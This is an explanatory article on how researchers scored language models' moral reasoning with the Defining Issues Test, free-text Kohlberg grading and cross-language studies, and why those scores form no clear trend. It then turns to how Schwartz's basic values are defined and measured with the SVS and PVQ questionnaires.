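GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the newspaper story. That maximum is 90 because only three of the story's 12 statements are post-conventional. On the prisoner story, GPT-4 scored less than six points above the score expected from random ranking. Its description as a graduate-level reasoner depends on the newspaper story, without which its average would be 51.8, just below the graduate range.

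The low scores partly reflect a preference for other kinds of statement, since ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat scored below random ranking on both the prisoner and the job applicant stories. All the models agreed that the employer, Mr Webster, should hire the minority applicant, so they would all have received full marks on a test that scored only verdicts. But Khandelwal and colleagues found that the models gave their ranking points on this story mainly to personal-interest considerations. On the prisoner story, they favoured considerations about law and social order, which fits the reasons ChatGPT gave Han.

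It is hard to say whether nine scores this far apart are abnormal, because people also find some DIT stories harder than others, and none of the studies compares the models' results with human results for each story. Some unevenness would be reasonable even in a very principled person, who might think that a school newspaper raises a question of rights and that an escaped prisoner raises a question of law. But because the scores vary so much, GPT-4's average of 55.68 can't be used to predict which considerations GPT-4 would rate as important in a tenth story.

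### Were the new stories a fair test?

The models did not score lower on the new stories than on the old ones, which suggests that they had not done well on the old stories because they had read about them. GPT-4 averaged 55.6 on the five old stories and 55.8 on the four new ones, while ChatGPT went up from 39.6 to 58.7 and Llama2-Chat from 38.4 to 62.0. The new stories have more post-conventional statements on average, so even a random ranking would score higher on them, but only by about five points.

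This is decent evidence against the idea that memorised answers produced the high scores, but only if the new stories are as hard as the old ones, and they are probably easier. Many of the new statements spell out the argument, whereas Rest's cryptic ones leave the respondent to supply it. In one of the new stories Timmy, a software engineer, finds a security flaw two hours before he is due to officiate at his best friend's wedding. The statements to be ranked include one that begins "Shouldn't Timmy protect the rights and interests of the customers", one about whether he will get a bonus or a promotion for finding the flaw, and one about whether he should have fun and collect some gifts at the wedding. It takes little moral insight to see which of these a thoughtful person is supposed to rank first. All three models in the table scored above 67 on this story.

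Obvious wording can't fully explain the models' scores. In one dilemma, a rich country called Auroria must decide whether to share its clean-energy technology with a hostile neighbour. The models scored only between 50 and 57 on it, even though the first statement in its list calls access to clean energy "a fundamental human right". In another, a teacher called Rajesh can rent a house near his school only if he hides that he eats meat. GPT-4 scored 20 points lower on this dilemma than the older ChatGPT.

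The four researchers each wrote one new story. All four then labelled every statement with a stage, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote any statement they could not agree on. They report no scores from people on the new stories, so we can't tell whether graduate students would outscore teenagers on them. The human ranges they quote come from the original DIT. On the five stories from that test, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat score just below the range of 40 to 46 given for college students and average adults. The models' reported equivalence to an average adult comes from the new stories, which no comparison group had taken.

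### The DIT-2 and newer chatbots

Later researchers used the DIT-2, which has five newer stories. The 2025 preprint *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* reports scores for seven models from four companies.

| Model | P-score | N2 score | Professional judgement (ICM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 71.10 | 0.86 |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 | 60.31 | 0.90 |
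| Gemini | 58 | 52.11 | 0.86 |
| Grok Premium Plus | 48 | 47.98 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44 | 55.07 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 44 | 46.53 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 18 | 36.20 | 0.32 |

The last column shows scores on an Intermediate Concepts Measure, a test that researchers build for a particular profession, here educational leaders. The University of Alabama's *About the Intermediate Concepts Measures (ICM)* explains that the DIT assesses "bedrock" moral schemas, while these measures work at a more specific level. The two tests put the models in broadly the same order, with ChatGPT-3.5 far behind on both, which makes it less likely that the DIT-2 scores are pure noise. But the similar order does not show that both tests measure the same moral ability, since a generally stronger model might do better on any long and intricate questionnaire.

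All seven P-scores are even whole numbers. The five stories have 50 ranking points in total, so each point is worth two per cent and a single complete test always gives an even score, while an average over several runs usually would not. The researchers therefore seem to have tested each model only once, so a gap of a few points between two models means very little.

ChatGPT-3.5's two scores are also hard to reconcile. Its P-score of 18 is lower than the average ninth-grader's in Rest's 1999 study, while its N2 score of 36.20 lies between the averages for first-year and final-year college students. In people, the two indices almost always agree. N2 uses the ratings as well as the rankings, so the model must have rated post-conventional statements well above personal-interest ones but left most of them out of its top four. It may have ranked statements about law and order first, which would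 be consistent with those ratings. Or its rankings may not have followed its ratings, in which case the questionnaire might have failed Rest's reliability check.

In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave the DIT-2 ten times each to Claude 4, Claude 4.1, ChatGPT 4o and ChatGPT 5 in the last week of August 2025. (Jiayu Han, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, is not the Han who tested ChatGPT in 2023.) They used three prompts for each story, first for the verdict, then for the ratings and then for the ranking, which made 15 prompts per run and 600 responses in all. The figures below are averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

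| Chatbot | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | P-score | N2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 (1.1) | 16.4 (1.5) | 63.0 (1.4) | 65.8 (1.5) |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 (2.5) | 20.0 (2.0) | 57.6 (1.1) | 58.7 (2.2) |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 (3.3) | 21.8 (3.4) | 59.4 (2.9) | 57.9 (1.5) |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 (1.3) | 21.4 (2.1) | 63.8 (1.3) | 64.3 (2.0) |

Every run of every chatbot produced a type 7 profile (consolidated post-conventional), the highest of the seven types. ChatGPT 5 gave the least weight to personal interest, significantly less than either version of Claude. (Han and Chua reverse this comparison in their text, but their table of averages is clear.) Each chatbot's three schema scores add up to exactly 100, so no ranking points went to the meaningless statements.

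Han and Chua rate Claude 4 as the most consistent of the four chatbots and ChatGPT 4o as the least, but their standard deviations may be too low. The unrounded standard deviation for Claude 4.1's P-score is 1.14, which no ten even numbers with an average of 57.6 can produce. Five whole numbers can, so Han and Chua may have combined runs before they calculated the spread, which would make the chatbots look more consistent than they were.

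Han and Chua used the same prompts in every run and do not report shuffling the statements. A chatbot that always chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, as GPT-3 tended to, would have been perfectly consistent under these conditions. Their result meets the first requirement for a stable commitment, that the answers stay the same when the test is repeated, but it does not show whether they would stay the same if the statements were reordered.

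Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 5, both released in August 2025, appear to be the newest models with a published DIT score. The closest work on a later model is by Kasat and colleagues, who tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but graded free-text answers instead of using the DIT. The models' average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 on a story about stolen food to 5.61 on the trolley problem, in which a person can save several lives by sacrificing one. GPT-4's DIT scores varied far more, from 31 to 87. The difference may come from the newer models, the language model that did the grading, or the response format. A model that writes its own reasons can appeal to a universal principle every time, while on the DIT it has to choose from 12 given statements.

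### Why the scores do not form a trend

Published scores have risen over time, from chance level with GPT-3 to the graduate range with GPT-4 and above that range with Claude and ChatGPT 5, but the studies differ too much to show that the models have improved.

| Study | Version | Prompts | Runs per model | P-scores | Human norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han | bDIT, three stories | 24 choices among three reasons | 1 | 45.8 | 1,596 undergraduates, median 50 |
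| Tanmay and colleagues | Five DIT-1 stories and four new ones | Verdict, ratings and ranking in one prompt, order shuffled | 48 per story | 29.8 to 55.7 | College students and adults 40–46, graduate students 53–63 |
| *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* | DIT-2, five stories | Standardised protocol | Apparently 1 | 18 to 72 | Graduate level 38.5–42.3 |
| Han and Chua | DIT-2, five stories | Separate prompts for verdict, ratings and ranking | 10 | 57.6 to 63.8 | None |

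The clearest reason for caution about these scores is that ChatGPT 4o scored 44 in one study and 59.4 in another on the same version of the test. The gap is more than five times the standard deviation that Han and Chua report for its repeated runs, so random variation probably doesn't explain it. The model itself may have differed, since OpenAI updated it several times under the same name, and the two teams may have worded their prompts differently. Its N2 scores were much closer, at 55.1 and 57.9. The ratings may be steadier than the rankings, but two studies aren't enough to establish that.

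Scores for older models vary even more between studies. The free ChatGPT of 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5, scored 45.8 on the bDIT and about 48 on the nine stories that Tanmay and colleagues used, while ChatGPT-3.5 scored 18 on the DIT-2. GPT-4 scored 55.7 on the nine stories and 44 on the DIT-2. Depending on which studies are compared, OpenAI's models appear to have lost nearly 12 points or gained about four between the early GPT-4 and ChatGPT 4o.

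The human norms are a second source of confusion because they differ between sources. A P-score of 44 is above the typical graduate range in the 2025 preprint, but typical of a college student or an average adult by the standard that Tanmay and colleagues use. It would fall about halfway between final-year college students and graduate students in Rest's 1999 sample. All three descriptions are defensible, so "graduate level" means little unless the researcher specifies which graduates and which version of the test.

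Comparisons within a single study are safer, since every model at least answered the same questions. In Han and Chua's study, the best available for recent models, newer versions did not consistently score higher. ChatGPT 5 scored 4.4 points higher than ChatGPT 4o, but Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 points lower than the version it replaced. Han and Chua suggest that frequent alignment adjustments may have constrained Claude 4.1's reasoning and that better architecture and more training data may have helped ChatGPT 5. These are guesses, because they had no access to how either company trained its models. Running a shuffled version of the same test would be an easier first step, since it would show whether the differences of about five points are real.

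## Does a high score show moral reasoning?

A person who scores 60 on the Defining Issues Test has probably had years of practice at weighing competing claims. A language model might get the same score for other reasons. It may just be good at the language of the test. It may have learned in training that people like talk of rights and principles, and favour it whatever the story. Or it may benefit because the test lists the considerations in advance, and identifying them may be the hardest part of the task. Researchers have found evidence for all three explanations, though each leaves some of the scores unexplained.

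### Skill with the language

Khandelwal and colleagues repeated Tanmay and colleagues' English test in five more languages, using the same nine stories and again 48 shuffled prompts per story. The figures below are average P-scores, and random ranking would average 30.6.

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
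| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | Not tested |

ChatGPT scored a little above the average adult in English and no better than chance in Hindi. A person who did badly on the test in a language they could barely read would not have become less principled, and the same goes for ChatGPT. It has no Hindi score for the escaped prisoner story, and the average of 25.6 counts that story as zero. The average over the other eight stories is 28.8, while random ranking would earn 31.3. Those eight scores probably come from very few usable answers. Five of them are exact multiples of ten, which a single ranking of one story always produces but an average over dozens of rankings seldom does.

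The amount of training text in each language explains much but not all of the pattern. Khandelwal and colleagues classify Hindi as having more text available than Swahili, yet GPT-4 and ChatGPT both did worse in Hindi.

GPT-4's average score stayed above 40, roughly the level of an average adult, in every language, but it dropped sharply on particular stories. On the Heinz dilemma, a short story about a stolen drug, it scored 64 in English and 60 in Spanish, but 38 in Russian, 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi. Random ranking would earn 25. GPT-4 read Russian and Chinese well, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the drops of 26 and 30 points in those languages. On the story about credit for a research paper, it scored higher in Hindi, Swahili, Spanish and Russian than in English.

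Nearly all of GPT-4's drop in score outside English came from the five original DIT stories. Its average on those fell from 55.6 in English to between 35.2 and 49.8 in the other languages, while its average on the four stories that Tanmay and colleagues wrote stayed between 51.4 and 59.6. GPT-4's training data may have included much more about Heinz and the other old dilemmas in English than in Hindi or Chinese, which would be another reason to suspect that it had partly memorised its answers. Alternatively, Rest's cryptic statements may lose more meaning in translation than the plainer new ones. The other two models do not show the same pattern. ChatGPT lost about as much on the new stories as on the old ones in Swahili, and Llama2-Chat lost far more on the new ones in Chinese.

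### The same score with a different verdict

GPT-4's scores in English and Russian were less than three points apart, and both fell in the range for graduate students. Yet its verdicts on what the people in the stories should do differed more between these two languages than between any other pair. ChatGPT scored lower in Russian than in English, but its verdicts in the two languages were quite similar. The models all gave the same verdict on the Webster story in every language, although their P-scores on that story were poor.

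The P-score excludes verdicts by design, but that is harder to accept when the same model gives both verdicts. If GPT-4 gives principles the same weight in both languages and still reaches different conclusions, something other than that weight explains the difference. Khandelwal and colleagues cite evidence that people, too, are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, apparently because it stirs less emotion. A change of verdict therefore doesn't distinguish models from people, but it does mean that a user can't predict what a model will recommend from a high score.

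Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the models may have absorbed the values of each language's speakers. Of the cultures in the study, Spain lies closest to the English-speaking countries and Russia lies furthest from them on the cultural map of the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. This fits the models' verdicts in those languages. But all three models gave clearly different verdicts in Russian and Chinese, even though Russia and China are near each other on the map.

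Translation could also account for some of the differences. Khandelwal and colleagues translated the stories and statements with Google's software and had native speakers check them. The native speakers changed only a word or two per story. The researchers then translated the models' answers back into English by machine before scoring them, which probably did little harm to the rankings because they consist mainly of item numbers. The translated statements are a bigger concern, since even a statement that native speakers judge accurate may sound more like a rule and less like a principle to a Hindi reader. Khandelwal and colleagues report no scores from people on the translated test that would show whether it does.

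*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap between languages, without relying on translation. It tested 13 models in six languages, and its latest version includes models released in 2026. One of its datasets, UniMoral, contains verdicts from native speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the majority of those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores measure agreement with popular verdicts, not the quality of reasoning, and some of the gap could arise if Hindi speakers agree less with one another. Still, the results suggest that the language problem persists in models released after 2023.

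A model can apparently reach different verdicts in different languages but give similar kinds of reasons for them. Farid and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations given by Qwen-3.5-27B, which had the best average results of the 13 models tested. Appeals to consequences were the most common kind in five of the six languages, and appeals to duty were the most common in Hindi.

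It is also unclear whether the language has its effect because a model misreads a Hindi story, or because it reads the story correctly but reasons about it differently in Hindi. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested the two separately. Khandelwal and colleagues could not separate them either, since Llama2-Chat sometimes answered Swahili and Chinese prompts in English.

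Fluency is not enough for a high score. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports DIT results for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, about 20 points below GPT-4 in each language, although its developers had trained it to reason in both. It could read the statements well but didn't rank the post-conventional ones highly. In both languages, it put responsibility to society and loyalty to one's profession ahead of kindness and autonomy. When the researchers asked R1 in Chinese whether the fictional country of Auroria should share its clean energy, it answered yes and explained what China has always advocated, although the story never mentions China.

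### A learned moral vocabulary

Kasat and colleagues dropped the statements and had their 13 models write free answers to six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell a patient the truth, stolen food, and a broken promise. They used three versions of each question, one that only asked for an answer, one that told the model to reason step by step, and one that told it to answer as a moral philosopher. The table shows how the grading model sorted the more than 600 answers.

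| Stage | Models' answers | Typical human figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Kasat and colleagues base their charge of "moral ventriloquism" largely on how little these results varied. They argue that if the models were really working out each problem, the stage should depend on the dilemma, the instructions and the size of the model. The stage hardly changed with any of these, and the differences between the three kinds of prompt were not statistically significant. The researchers also point to the models whose choices did not match their high-stage reasons.

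Models can identify which of Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning are considered admirable. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), eight chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude, estimated what share of their own difficult moral decisions belonged to each stage. They placed most of their own reasoning at stages 5 and 6 but spread people's reasoning more widely across all six. The study treats this as a finding about the models' rhetoric, not a sign of moral maturity. It also warns that a famous dilemma may prompt a model to repeat a familiar summary of the debate instead of judging the case.

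Some evidence also suggests that models have learned acceptable conclusions better than the arguments for them. MINT Lab describes MoReBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios for which experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good moral reasoning. Models averaged 77.5% on the criteria about avoiding harm and only 41.5% on those about logical reasoning.

Models are not just reciting what they have learned. Farid and colleagues compared answers from OLMo-2, a model with searchable training data, with training passages they retrieved, and found that only about 3% of the text in its English answers matched word for word. Answers that agreed with the human verdict contained no more copied text than answers that disagreed.

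### How strong is the case for ventriloquism?

The scoring is one weak point. Kasat and colleagues compared three judges (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3), whose average stage scores were 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. Judges with similar averages can still disagree about individual answers. And if all three overrate lofty language, their scores would agree but all be too high. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend checking the scores against human ones.

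The human baseline is also rough. Its percentages are round figures, and the main source Kasat and colleagues cite for it is the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The survey recorded people's choices but not their reasons, so it cannot show how many people reason at stage 4. Kasat and colleagues also draw on the wider literature on moral development, but even good interview data would be awkward to compare with the models' answers, because Kohlberg's interviewees spoke without preparation, while the models wrote polished responses that averaged about 200 to 400 words.

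Some of the published figures contradict one another. Kasat and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the models' distribution of stages is from the human one. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In one of their charts, the models' divergences range from about 0.20 to 0.76, but in another every model is above 0.60 and the average is 0.71. The percentages in the table above imply a divergence of only about 0.36. A model can exceed 0.60 only if practically all its answers are at stages 5 and 6. A chart in the appendix shows almost exactly that, with only two of the 13 models giving any stage 4 answers. The share of post-conventional answers could therefore be 86%, as in the table, or nearer 98%. Both are far above the human figure, so the main finding holds, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

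The scores cluster near the top of the scale, which makes it hard to detect the effect of other factors. The prompt may have mattered more than the statistical test suggests. The average stage rose from 5.20 with the plain question to 5.61 in the philosopher's role, a larger difference than between any two dilemmas. With only 13 models, a test can easily miss a difference of that size.

A model can reason at the same stage in every dilemma and still respond to the differences between them. Nearly all the models chose to break the rule in the trolley, stolen food and broken promise dilemmas, and nearly all chose to follow it in the doctor's dilemma. Someone who appeals to the right to life in one case and to a patient's right to the truth in another is reasoning at the same stage but giving different answers.

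The apparent mismatch between reasons and choices depends on how the researchers classified the choices. In one chart, they count breaking the rule as the principled action. By that standard, a model that tells the patient the truth because patients have a right to it has reasoned at a high stage but acted at a low one. Kohlberg's theory doesn't assign actions to stages this way, since people at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. A better test of whether a model's choices follow its reasons would check which choice each reason supports in the particular case.

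It is also uncertain whether training on human feedback caused the high stages. Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that had less of this training on moral questions, as a partial control. Its moral vocabulary was plainer, as they expected, but its average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek-R1's and higher than six other models', including GPT-4o's.

The argument's most questionable claim is that a real moral reasoner must have passed through the lower stages. Children learn about punishment long before they learn about constitutions, so their moral thinking develops in a natural order. A language model is trained on playground quarrels and works of philosophy in the same run, so it could learn to reason well without going through a phase of fearing punishment. Testing thirteen finished models cannot show how a model's reasoning developed. To study that, researchers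 would have to test a single model repeatedly during its training.

Kasat and colleagues are more careful about this than their label suggests. They use Kohlberg's stages as a diagnostic tool, and say that behaviour alone cannot prove that the reasoning is not genuine. Their evidence does support the claim that a judge's label for a model's prose reveals little about how the model reached its choice. A study that MINT Lab also reviews, which tested more than 50 models on 640 versions of the trolley problem, supports the same conclusion. The models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, but shifted towards consequences when they explained an answer afterwards. At least one of these accounts must be an incomplete guide to what produced the answer.

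### Help from the list of considerations

The DIT lists 12 considerations that might matter in each story, so respondents only have to weigh them. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can also identify such considerations themselves.

One study divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and recognising what further information would help. Six models and a group of people without training in philosophy did all five tasks on 12 cases from published datasets. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and judged which was better on each task.

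On these published cases, no model did significantly worse than the lay people at any task, and four did better at identifying what mattered. The results imply that judges would prefer GPT-4o's answer on this task to a lay person's about 58% of the time.

For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues chose 12 cases from an unpublished collection, in which relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. They also had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words that might give the answer away. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. Claude's estimated chance of beating a lay person on this task fell from about 53% to about 41%. Claude and Gemini also had trouble weighing the relevant features, but none of the six models fell significantly behind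 people at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

This is good evidence that standard cases make some models look better at moral reasoning than they are, but it has limits. The researchers picked the best human answer to each case by hand, so the models were compared with good answers, not average ones. But they did this in both experiments, so it is unlikely to have caused the reversal. Differences in writing style may have swayed the judges. The judges also rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people, so either philosophical training adds little in everyday cases or lay judges cannot recognise what it adds. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on the new cases because it helped rewrite them. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do better.

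The DIT is more like the first experiment than the second. A respondent can do well on the student newspaper story without noticing unprompted that it raises a question about free speech, if they recognise the point when they see it in the list. The list helps most in the stories that Tanmay and colleagues wrote, because their statements are plainer.

### Recognising reasons and producing them

Rest expected people to find it easier to recognise a principled consideration than to produce one. The reverse may be true of language models. Two of the models Kasat and colleagues tested have done both tasks.

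DeepSeek-R1's free answers averaged stage 5.33, well into the post-conventional range, but its DIT score in English was only 35. GPT-4o's free answers averaged 5.22, and its P-score on the DIT-2 was 44 in one study and 59.4 in another. The two models therefore scored about the same when they wrote their own reasons, but R1 scored well below GPT-4o when ranking reasons it was given. The dilemmas were not the same, but R1's DIT score still suggests that it does not put universal principles first in every task.

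Part of the explanation may be that a judge has to choose one main stage for a whole answer, while the DIT also counts the considerations ranked second, third and fourth. If a model writes that Heinz should steal the drug because his wife's right to life outweighs the inventor's property, and also mentions the law, his love for her and the risk of prison, the judge will probably call the answer stage 5 or 6. If the model ranked the same four considerations on the DIT, with the right to life first, it would earn four of the ten points, a P-score of only 40.

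This could also help explain why GPT-4's DIT scores differed so widely between stories while the average stage of the free answers hardly changed. But the comparison is loose, because Heinz is the only story in both studies and GPT-4 was not among the 13 models that wrote free answers. The free-text figures are also averages over all 13 models, which smooths out any variation between stories in each model's scores. A more direct test would have one model rank the statements and write its own answers for the same set of stories, with people scoring the writing.

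Recognising a good reason and ranking several are also different skills. MINT Lab reports that on MoralBench, another test of moral judgement, models that did well at agreeing or disagreeing with single statements often did poorly at choosing between two. A model can agree with many good statements separately without having any priorities among them. The DIT's ranking task forces a choice, so a model's rankings deserve more attention than its ratings.

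Another existing test could detect models that choose their reasons to suit their verdict. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), which introduced the UniMoral dataset, describes Georg Lind's Moral Competence Test. Respondents rate arguments for and against a position, and the score reflects how consistently they apply their principles. A respondent who approves of principled arguments only when they support the preferred side would score low. But a model that responds only to lofty wording would rate lofty arguments highly on both sides and score high.

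Kasat and colleagues propose pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer leads to the wrong action. These should distinguish models that follow an argument to its conclusion from models that judge it by how it sounds, which should fail.

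## How are Schwartz's basic values measured?

Schwartz's basic values are goals that people rank by importance. They are broader than attitudes because they apply across situations. Honesty can apply at work, in sport and with friends, whereas an attitude to a new tax concerns only the tax. The ranking matters because most actions serve some values and work against others. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives the example of going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

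Schwartz wanted to measure values with questions whose answers would not depend on current events. Survey researchers had often tried to infer values from opinions. One popular scale, for example, sorts people into materialists and post-materialists, partly by whether they choose "fighting rising prices" as a goal for their country. When researchers replaced that goal with "creating more jobs", the number of people classed as materialists changed substantially, because the answers depended on whether inflation or unemployment was the bigger worry at the time.

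### Ten values or 19

Schwartz derived his values from three problems that people everywhere have to solve: meeting their biological needs, coordinating with one another, and keeping the group alive. The table lists the ten original values in their order around the value circle, where the last value is next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group | Subdivisions in the refined theory |
|---|---|---|---|
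| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people and nature | Self-transcendence | Concern (equality and justice), nature, tolerance |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation | None |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Conservation | Interpersonal, rules |
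| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation | Personal, societal |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance, resources |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | None |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change, partly self-enhancement | None |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | None |
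| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change | Thought, action |

The four higher-order groups form two opposed pairs. Self-transcendence (concern for others) conflicts with self-enhancement (pursuit of one's own interests), and openness to change conflicts with conservation.

Schwartz compares the circle of values to a colour wheel, where colours blend into one another and people can divide them as finely as they like. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle into 19 values. It splits six of the ten values into 13 narrower ones, keeps four whole, and adds two. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security. Humility, the recognition of one's own insignificance, lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

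The finer division can reveal differences that the ten values hide. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who gave more weight to the security of society were more likely to think immigration has bad consequences, but the weight they gave to their personal security did not predict their view.

### The value circle in one decision

Suppose Leila has one free evening before an interview for promotion, and a close friend whose marriage has just ended asks her to come over. If she goes, she acts on benevolence but gives up preparation that would serve achievement. She also acts against power, which is next to achievement on the circle, because the promotion would bring authority and a higher salary. Going is compatible with conformity, which is close to benevolence, because refusing would upset her friend.

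Benevolence and achievement tend to conflict, but some actions serve both. For example, a nurse can earn a promotion by looking after patients well.

The values' circular order also implies a pattern in behaviour. If benevolence makes an action more likely and power makes it less likely, the effects of the other values should decrease step by step around the circle from benevolence to power. Schwartz tested this in Israel with 90 participants, who chose how to divide money between themselves and an anonymous member of their group. To cooperate, a participant gave up the equivalent of 20 euro cents so the other person received as much as possible. Cooperation correlated at 0.38 with benevolence and at −0.37 with power, and the correlations for the other eight values followed the predicted order exactly.

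Among participants who rated benevolence above the median and power below it, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in each of the other three combinations. These groups averaged just over 20 people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. Participants who rated both benevolence and power above the median were unlikely to cooperate, so a value score means little without the scores for competing values.

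### From abstract words to portraits

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists 56 or 57 abstract values, such as equality and pleasure, each with a short explanation. Respondents pick their most and least important values, then rate every value on the list as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The survey worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling.

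The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) replaces the abstract words with 40 short descriptions of people. One describes a man who enjoys having new ideas and doing things his own way, which indicates self-direction. Another describes a man who wants a lot of money and expensive possessions, which indicates power. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

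The questionnaire never mentions values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) explains that people can recognise their own values in a comparison even if they have no abstract idea of them. Rest gave a similar reason for having people rate moral considerations instead of producing their own.

The 57-item PVQ-RR has three portraits for each of the 19 values. Each portrait is a single sentence, because respondents might agree with only half of a longer one. Four of the six possible answers express some similarity to the portrait and only two express none, because people tend to regard most values as desirable. The table includes the 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses. The table's last column gives Cronbach's alpha, here for the items that measure the same value.

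| Questionnaire | Items | What respondents rate | Average alpha for the ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 56 or 57 | Abstract values | 0.61 |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Two-sentence portraits | 0.57 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Two-sentence portraits | 0.64 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | One-sentence portraits | 0.77 |

On the European Social Survey's form, 1 means the respondent is most like the person described, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends reversing the answers before calculating scores. A researcher who skips this step will get the values in reverse order, and most people will appear to care more about power than about their families.

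### Centring the scores

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything and others are sparing with them. To remove this difference, researchers subtract each respondent's average over all the items:

Centred score for a value = average of the items for that value − average of all items

Take two respondents, Amira and Ben.

| | Universalism | Power | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira's raw averages | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
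| Ben's raw averages | 6.0 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Centred scores for both | +1.3 | −1.9 | 0 |

Amira and Ben have the same priorities on these two values. A study that compared raw averages would report that Ben cares more than Amira about both power and humanity, but only because he tends to choose higher numbers.

Raw averages can reverse a comparison. Suppose a third respondent, Chloe, averages 2.5 on power and 3.5 overall. Her raw power score is lower than Ben's, but her centred score of −1.0 is higher than his, so power ranks higher among her priorities than among his. The same could happen with two chatbots if one tends to agree with any description it is given.

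Schwartz centres ratings because he thinks behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, and so on how important each value is relative to the others. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that centring may remove information, because a person's average rating can reflect how much values guide that person in general, as well as a habit of using the scale. For example, someone who gives every value a low rating may not care much about guiding principles at all.

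Their objection matters for any claim about how strongly a respondent holds a value. A respondent who answers 6 to every item and one who answers 1 to every item both have centred scores of zero on every value. Centred scores can show which value a respondent puts first, but not whether the respondent cares much about any value. A careful study would also report each respondent's average across all items.

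### How researchers test the circle

To test whether the values form a circle, researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of values across many people's answers. For example, people who rate stimulation higher than others do may also rate hedonism higher and security lower. Multidimensional scaling then turns the correlations into a map, placing values with strong positive correlations close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. This is like reconstructing a map of a country from a table of the distances between its towns. If the theory is right, the values form a ring in the predicted order.

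Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) did this with PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. On the map for all the groups combined, the 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order. Each group's own map matched the combined one well on the first dimension. On the second, 40 groups matched well, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not.

The perfect order is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because researchers had already used earlier data to correct the prediction. The 2012 version of the theory placed universalism between self-direction and benevolence. In all 15 samples of the 2012 study, universalism and benevolence appeared in the reverse order, apart from one part of universalism in three samples. The 2021 study tested a circle with the two values swapped. It was still a real test, because it used new respondents from many more countries.

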